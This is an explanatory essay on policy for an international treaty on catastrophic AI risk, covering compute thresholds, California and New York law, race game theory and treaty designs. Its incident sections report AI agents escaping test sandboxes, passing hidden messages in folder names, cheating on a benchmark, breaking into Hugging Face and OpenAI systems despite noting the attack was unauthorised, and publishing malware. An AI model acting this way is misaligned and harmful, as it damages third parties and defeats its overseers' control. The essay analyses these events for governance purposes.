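# An international treaty on catastrophic AI risk, and what California and New York law could contribute to it

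## Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and the three levels of law

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Some scientists, lawyers and former officials, and the heads of some of those companies, argue that such models could cause deaths or damage on a scale that no single country could contain, and that governments should limit their development by treaty. No such treaty exists. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier AI either, and the American laws written specifically for its catastrophic risks come from a few states, chiefly California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act).

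### Frontier models and training compute

"Most capable" is an awkward phrase to put in a law, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists and people have tested it, and often not fully even then. Legislators have therefore turned to a quantity that a developer can estimate in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in order to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. For a model that uses all its parameters in every calculation, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

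training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The California and New York laws treat a model as a frontier model if training it takes more than 10^26 operations. A model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 17 trillion tokens of training text (the word fragments it learns from) needs about that many.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. One chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand would need about 39 days at peak speed, or about three months at 40% of peak, which is more typical of a real training run. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

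Few companies can spend on that scale, and fewer could absorb the loss if the model disappointed. Google abandoned its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro model in 2026. Training a model of that class can cost up to $400 million, plus the cost of computing power and specialist staff, according to an analyst quoted in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Having so few developers to watch makes regulators' work easier, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so over time more capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold.

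### Four kinds of catastrophic harm

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. Four kinds of harm are at issue:

- A model gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.
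- A model, again without meaningful oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- A model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Developers already test for much of this. In its safety report on the model Muse Spark, Meta assessed chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Serious crime was the only kind of harm without its own heading. The categories overlap in practice. An agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's servers has both escaped control and committed a cyberattack. Several agents did this in 2026.

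### State, federal and international law

Three levels of law could apply to a company that trains such a model. A state legislature can regulate companies that do business in its state, and California's statutes reach much of the industry because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Congress can legislate for the whole country, and a valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. International law operates between countries, which mostly take on new obligations only by agreeing to them.

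A treaty is a written agreement between countries that binds them under international law. Governments usually sign the text first and ratify it later. For a treaty in the constitutional sense, the US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A country that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other parties may demand redress or retaliate within limits, but no world police force will make it comply. A non-binding commitment, such as a declaration, a set of principles or a pledge, creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one harms its reputation and perhaps loses goodwill. These commitments are still useful because governments can agree on them in weeks and companies can sign them too.

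Companies are not normally parties to treaties. A treaty that capped training compute would bind the United States, which would then need domestic law to bind OpenAI or Google. That requires writing definitions, collecting reports and imposing fines, and American states have started on this work before Congress.

At the international level, no treaty currently limits how capable a model a developer may build. Governments have issued declarations on AI safety, and the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. At the federal level, general laws such as those on computer crime and exports apply to AI companies.

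### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

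Anyone who can find such flaws can also exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic expected it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

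The restriction on models of this class lasted two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The safeguards may well have justified the change. But Anthropic itself decided both to impose the restriction and to lift it, and its restraint in April did not limit what other developers could train or release.

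### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products to see what the models could do without them. An internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

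The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandboxes let them fetch software packages from an internal server, and from 8 July agents used previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet. They also left messages on the server by writing them into folder names that other agents could read.

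OpenAI let three outsiders examine what happened next. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field.

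The agents were trying to cheat on the test and thought they might find solutions or clues about the scoring on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the company's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part. Over the following six days agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

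OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the package server until it failed, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing. The company did not detect the wider intrusion until 19 July. It connected the intrusion with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced a breach. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

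Besides making repairs, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, 2026). At the end of August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said developers should pace the growth of capabilities when safeguards need time to catch up.

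Most of this account rests on OpenAI's own investigation. The outsiders had six days on its premises and concentrated on one week of events. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the outsiders reported that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI chose to disclose this much and, as Platformer observed, "was not required to make this level of detail public".

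### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Most of the other containment failures that came to light that summer and autumn had a simpler cause. Irregular, an Israeli firm that runs cybersecurity tests for AI companies, had left internet access open in test environments that should have been closed, so the models did not have to break out.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January. In each case, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude entered real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. An internal research model stopped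 when it identified its environment as real. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence.

At first the company regarded these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It changed its mind after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have changed how the model behaves when a connection is open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which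 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Meta announced on 5 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, reported that Irregular's environment was again at fault, and that OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach days earlier, separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta questioning the company's containment and its rules for testing models with reduced safeguards. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using credentials it found online. In a statement in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google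 said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported that Irregular informed Google in late July, but that Google publicly confirmed the breaches only after a Wall Street Journal report.

One contractor's error was behind most of the failures across the four companies, so the failures were less independent than they appear. None of the companies reported deaths, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack is the stronger evidence on loss of control, because the agents in that attack defeated barriers that OpenAI had put up to contain them.

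The breaches led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, as does a country that slows its own companies, so the discussion turned to international agreement. What would a treaty on frontier AI have to contain, and how could its parties check each other's compliance? What can the laws of California and New York, which bind companies and not countries, contribute to such a treaty?

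## The argument for an international agreement, premise by premise

The case for a treaty on frontier AI has four premises:

1. Frontier AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. No company or country can remove the risk alone, because rivals would overtake whoever slowed down.
4. A binding agreement, with checks on compliance, would change that incentive.

People who accept all four premises still want different things. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that the warnings from company heads require urgent international legal efforts. Harold Koh was once the US State Department's chief lawyer. Robinson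 and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, pointed out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slower pace rather than a ban. He put global coordination last of three steps, after independent evaluators inside each company and joint standards among companies in democracies.

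Most of the serious critics grant that AI is dangerous. They doubt that a treaty would work, or they fear what it would cost.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) said extinction or complete disempowerment may be more likely than not.

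Surveys give lower but still worrying numbers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Median forecasts for extinction itself are often near 5%.

These figures are judgments, because there are no past cases to derive them from, and people who are skilled at building models are not necessarily good at forecasting events decades away. Hubinger gave his own view, not Anthropic's, and rated the risk from current models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He is worried about future systems that improve themselves, for which Anthropic has no alignment plan yet. In its August assessment, Anthropic rated the present risk from certain kinds of misalignment as low. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm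 from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*.

Amodei's evidence is more specific. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones in that attack, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is also a forecast, but it starts from a real event. The damage he describes falls far short of extinction, but it is at least 100 times the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws.

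Sceptics raise different objections. According to The AZB, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some warnings could reflect marketing pressure as AI companies prepare to sell shares. That motive is plausible for a company, but less so for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the same fear. The political scientist Ian Bremmer sees the biggest risks in how people choose to use AI, according to GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026). Those choices could include using a model to make a pathogen, so his point affects which catastrophe to expect more than whether to expect one. Fist, Khan and colleagues make the most careful objection in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think it less clear how much automation would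 speed up progress in capabilities or create severe risks.

The argument for an agreement doesn't require a high probability of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long postponement, takes 10% as a figure that many experts accept and asks what governments should do even at that level. But even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Such a calculation can justify almost anything if someone makes up the probability, so the argument needs independent reasons to think the chance is more than negligible. One such reason is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents defeated OpenAI's own containment.

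A single percentage also hides the fact that the risk depends on policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that developers and governments can change the risk, and rejects the image of a dice roll with fixed odds. On this view, the relevant number for a treaty is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

### Harm across borders

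The premise that these risks cross borders is the easiest to defend. Claude Mythos 5 put its malicious package in a repository that programmers all over the world use. A botnet exploits the same software in every country, a pathogen travels with its hosts, and a model that escaped its developer could steal computing power anywhere. A British government spokesperson said in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* that "these risks do not stop at national borders".

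Most countries build no frontier models. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, argued in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that these countries may still bear a disproportionate share of the harm from cyberattacks and fraud. He called apocalyptic claims "unproven" but still wanted international rules. A country like Kenya has no say in how OpenAI tests its agents, and its laws apply to the company only where it does business there.

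Existing international law arguably already requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, according to an article in Just Security, an online law journal. But this general duty does not specify how much testing is enough, and other states would usually discover a breach only after the damage was done. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

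Cross-border harm does not by itself require a treaty. If the country where a dangerous model originates could prevent the harm without an unacceptable sacrifice, its own legislature could act and everyone else would benefit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two further reasons why researchers favour international rules: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance probably needs several governments, and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

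### The incentive to race

Companies already feel this pressure. According to The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would warrant caution, then moved them as competition grew. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the stakes but "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that AI company employees wrote a letter in July 2026 asking for a slowdown that outsiders could verify, with the same rules for every company at the same time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic similarly concluded that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

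The problem resembles a simple game in which two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. A's payoff is listed first, and each country prefers a higher number.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because a country that believes a false promise and holds back gets 1.

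*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same structure in a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows capability growth, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure against its rival, even though its models become safer.

The United States may not face this game yet. *America First*, an essay on pacing, starts from the claim that only one country can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether the US could slow down by itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require its companies to slow down with little preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving models, including those that companies use only internally. This is a good objection to the claim that nothing can happen before a treaty.

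But a lead gives American developers only limited time. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and American developers stop, China will draw level in about nine months, or sooner if Chinese developers learn from American models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" on model intelligence. A unilateral slowdown could begin at once and provide some time for safety work, but probably not all the time that work needs.

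### How detection and penalties change the game

Now suppose both countries sign a treaty. If one of them races anyway, the other parties detect it with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 4 − *ps* on average, while restraint is still worth 3. Restraint pays at least as well when

4 − *ps* ≤ 3, which means *ps* ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must be at least 50%. With a penalty of 4, 25% is enough. A penalty below 1 is too small even if detection is certain. At exactly *ps* = 1 a country is indifferent, so a real agreement would need some margin.

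*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead models the penalty as losing the benefit from a round of development. A developer that skips precautions and works twice as fast as its careful rival gets two-thirds of the benefit in a round if nobody finds out. If someone does, the rival gets all of it. Two careful developers would each get half. A 25% chance of discovery therefore cancels the careless developer's advantage in that round, leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the prize for finishing first.

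Miotti suggests that members use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to penalize a country that develops superintelligence. They could also start racing again. If the game repeats and one violation ends restraint for good, a country that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, compared with 3 in every round for complying. Cheating then gains nothing for a country that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Punishment works less well if a single round could settle the contest, because the winner might be too far ahead to punish, so *p* has to be the chance of detecting a violation in time to punish it.

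The size of the prize matters just as much. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 4 to 8, *ps* must reach 5, so a penalty of 2 would fail even if detection were certain. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A leader who takes this literally will race unless the penalty is very large or there are very good reasons to think that the prize is smaller than it looks.

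Critics expect rivals to cheat on an agreement, and The New Indian Express supports this objection with examples from nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because other countries could detect those from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they could not detect that way. The American–Soviet arms limits of the 1970s capped missiles, which satellites can count. Satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions.

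Miotti answers the cheating objection by arguing that superintelligence needs a large industrial process. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and mostly to Nvidia's designs. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images, so large construction is fairly easy to detect, but it is much harder to tell what happens inside the buildings. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and chips could make the process too small to monitor within a few years. The risk of cheating therefore limits what a treaty can usefully prohibit, and the objection gets stronger the longer governments wait.

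He also notes that people once doubted that nuclear non-proliferation would work, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the non-proliferation treaty came into force only in 1970, after 25 years without a nuclear attack, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since. Still, the treaty may have kept many other countries from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them now.

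### When the country that races also loses

The game so far treats AI as an ordinary prize. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger the country that built it too. Let *c* be the expected loss to each country once either of them races: the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. With *c* = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
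| **A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings a country 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if it also holds back, so joint restraint is stable without any penalty. Joint racing is also stable, because if B races, A faces the danger whatever it does and would rather not lose the contest too. Each country will therefore hold back only if it trusts the other to do so.

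A treaty is easier to sustain here because it mainly has to reassure the parties. Fear and punishment also add together, so joint restraint holds when *c* + *ps* ≥ 1. If *c* is 0.6, a penalty of 2 requires only a 20% chance of detection, compared with 50% when *c* is 0.

Roussel and colleagues analyse a fuller version. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both countries *C*. A country that pauses creates no risk. One that races improves its odds of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Let *P* be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about the technology. A country then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

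*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For two equally matched countries, with a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 for *C*. Below that, both countries race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the first threshold drops to about 0.8. Someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as victory would be good should therefore want a joint pause even in the winner-takes-all case.

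The result depends heavily on the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues chose after reviewing the expert surveys, and on governments sharing their view of *C*. The model has only two players and one round, and they expect more players would leave less room for a pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Still, in their analysis a moratorium goes against national self-interest only under some beliefs about the danger, contrary to the common claim that it must.

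### Whether the leader should keep its lead

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism. It argues that Chinese developers are held back by a shortage of computing power and stay close partly by exploiting loopholes in US export controls. Amodei wants to slow AI development without letting China overtake, and supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

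The think tank's point applies to a country that stops alone, whereas a treaty would also bind China. The worry about authoritarian power is harder to answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

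Widening the lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. In the Roussel model, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and the other numbers are unchanged, it pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The laggard pauses only once *C* exceeds about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two were level. It has little chance of winning if both pause, and racing roughly triples that chance. The New Indian Express reads Amodei's plan as an attempt to manage this situation with export controls, when the laggard's fear of a catastrophe is what would end it. The model may understate the value of export controls, since it assumes that a country short of chips gets the same boost from racing as any other.

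A country that is losing the AI race could do something worse than keep racing, such as start a conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing exercises in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. States that were behind frequently started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance, even when safety work had gone well. The exercises are weak evidence about real governments because they record what players imagined governments would do, but they make trying to keep the lead look less cautious.

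### Delayed benefits and entrenched power

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people would die during a delay who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. A two-year slowdown would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by one point. A 20-year ban would have to cut it by 7.5 points to break even. This objection to delay is much stronger against a long ban than against a short slowdown, and people could keep using existing models under either.

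One way to preserve AI's benefits is to control the release of models but not their development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which may invent compounds freely but must test them before sale. The comparison fails for loss of control because a model can do damage without being released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

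Critics also suspect that rules would protect the companies asking for them. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries tend to capture their regulators, and The New Indian Express applies his theory to Amodei's plan. China's Global Times made the same charge about countries, calling the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge has some merit, because a limit on further progress would freeze the present ranking, with American companies at the top.

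The usual reply is that the heaviest duties would fall on the leaders, since only they train models above a high compute threshold. That addresses the worry about small companies better than the worry about China. Ohemeng-Boamah takes the suspicion seriously and wants independent evaluators and a formal voice for countries without frontier developers. The form of the rules also matters, because a licensing system gives someone the power to choose who may build the most capable models, and officials or companies could abuse that power. A ban that applied to everyone would involve no licences, though enforcing it would still require intrusive powers.

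### Domestic law, export controls and deterrence

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law review article, asks whether states should use international law to govern AI at all. One reason for doubt is that, according to an article in Just Security, the global response failed when the chatbot Grok produced child sexual abuse material, even though no country protects such material as free expression.

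Export controls can slow a rival, but they do not restrain developers in the country that imposes them. In the 2026 incidents, every company whose agents broke into outside systems was American.

States might also deter each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that they do so by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. In the game, this threat makes *s* large without any negotiation. It still needs a high *p*, because a government has to know what its rival is building before it can respond. Without agreed limits, each government would also decide for itself which project justified an attack, and could mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one.

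Domestic law is the most practical alternative. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They would accept only measures that target serious and irreversible harms, do little harm if the feared risks never appear, and do not put cautious developers or countries at a disadvantage. Their 23 recommendations include more transparency about automated AI research, stronger government expertise and a longer American lead over China. They also recommend research on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements, and diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible.

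## What a treaty would prohibit or require

Governments drafting a treaty could draw on designs that researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have published since 2023. These range from a decades-long ban on training large models to a body that would set safety standards and list the countries that ignore them. The designs differ most in their trigger, the test that decides which models the rules apply to.

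### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed design comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that sorts new training runs by size:

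- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs the coalition's approval. Inspectors monitor it and check that the developer uses only approved methods.
- A smaller run needs no permission.

These limits are low enough that several companies had already passed the upper one by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. MIRI's team chose cautious figures because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

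The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for the approval rule, and five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but could hardly evade the ban.

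That would change if researchers kept finding better algorithms. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, and the same 16 chips could produce the equivalent of a present-day 10^24 model in about ten weeks. A single advance can also bring a large saving. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. The draft therefore bans research that would advance general AI or make the agreement harder to check. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so a ban is at least conceivable, but MIRI's team concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

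The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. The ban has no fixed term and might last for decades. MIRI's team suggests that governments might lift it when alignment research has years of demonstrated success, experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and an internationally monitored project can proceed with care. The team leaves the exact conditions open to debate, and the United States and China, as rivals, could easily disagree about whether they had been met.

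MIRI's team wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run models. The design assumes they will act in time, but that assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2025 because models across the industry have begun to do that work, as Amodei warned. A ban on new training would leave those models running in company data centres, where they could look for the algorithms that the research ban is meant to prevent.

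In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes a narrower ban, which would cover only superintelligence and allow other AI development, including for defence. He describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A regulator cannot check in advance whether a system fits that description, and checking afterwards is too late. An earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), instead sets a threshold of 10^21 operations, a thousandth of MIRI's upper limit. It adapts principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

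### Permission above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let developers train large models under supervision. If training exceeds a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Presidents Trump and Xi should sign a treaty of this type and that China should join the network.

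Such a treaty needs no end date, because it stops only the models that the institutes judge too dangerous. It does much less harm than MIRI's ban if the danger turns out to be small, but offers much less protection if the auditors miss something. It also requires governments to give up more control than the word "audit" suggests, since foreign officials could help to stop a project at an American or Chinese company.

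Some designs combine supervision with a ban. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5×10^25. The laboratory would also do alignment research. This would remove the race between companies to train models above the lower limit, but it would give a single institution control of the most capable models.

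### Red lines

A red line prohibits a particular use of AI, or a particular behaviour by an AI system, whatever the model's size. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former political leaders launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons (a use) and a system copying itself without permission (a behaviour). Less than a month before the deadline, governments have reached no general agreement.

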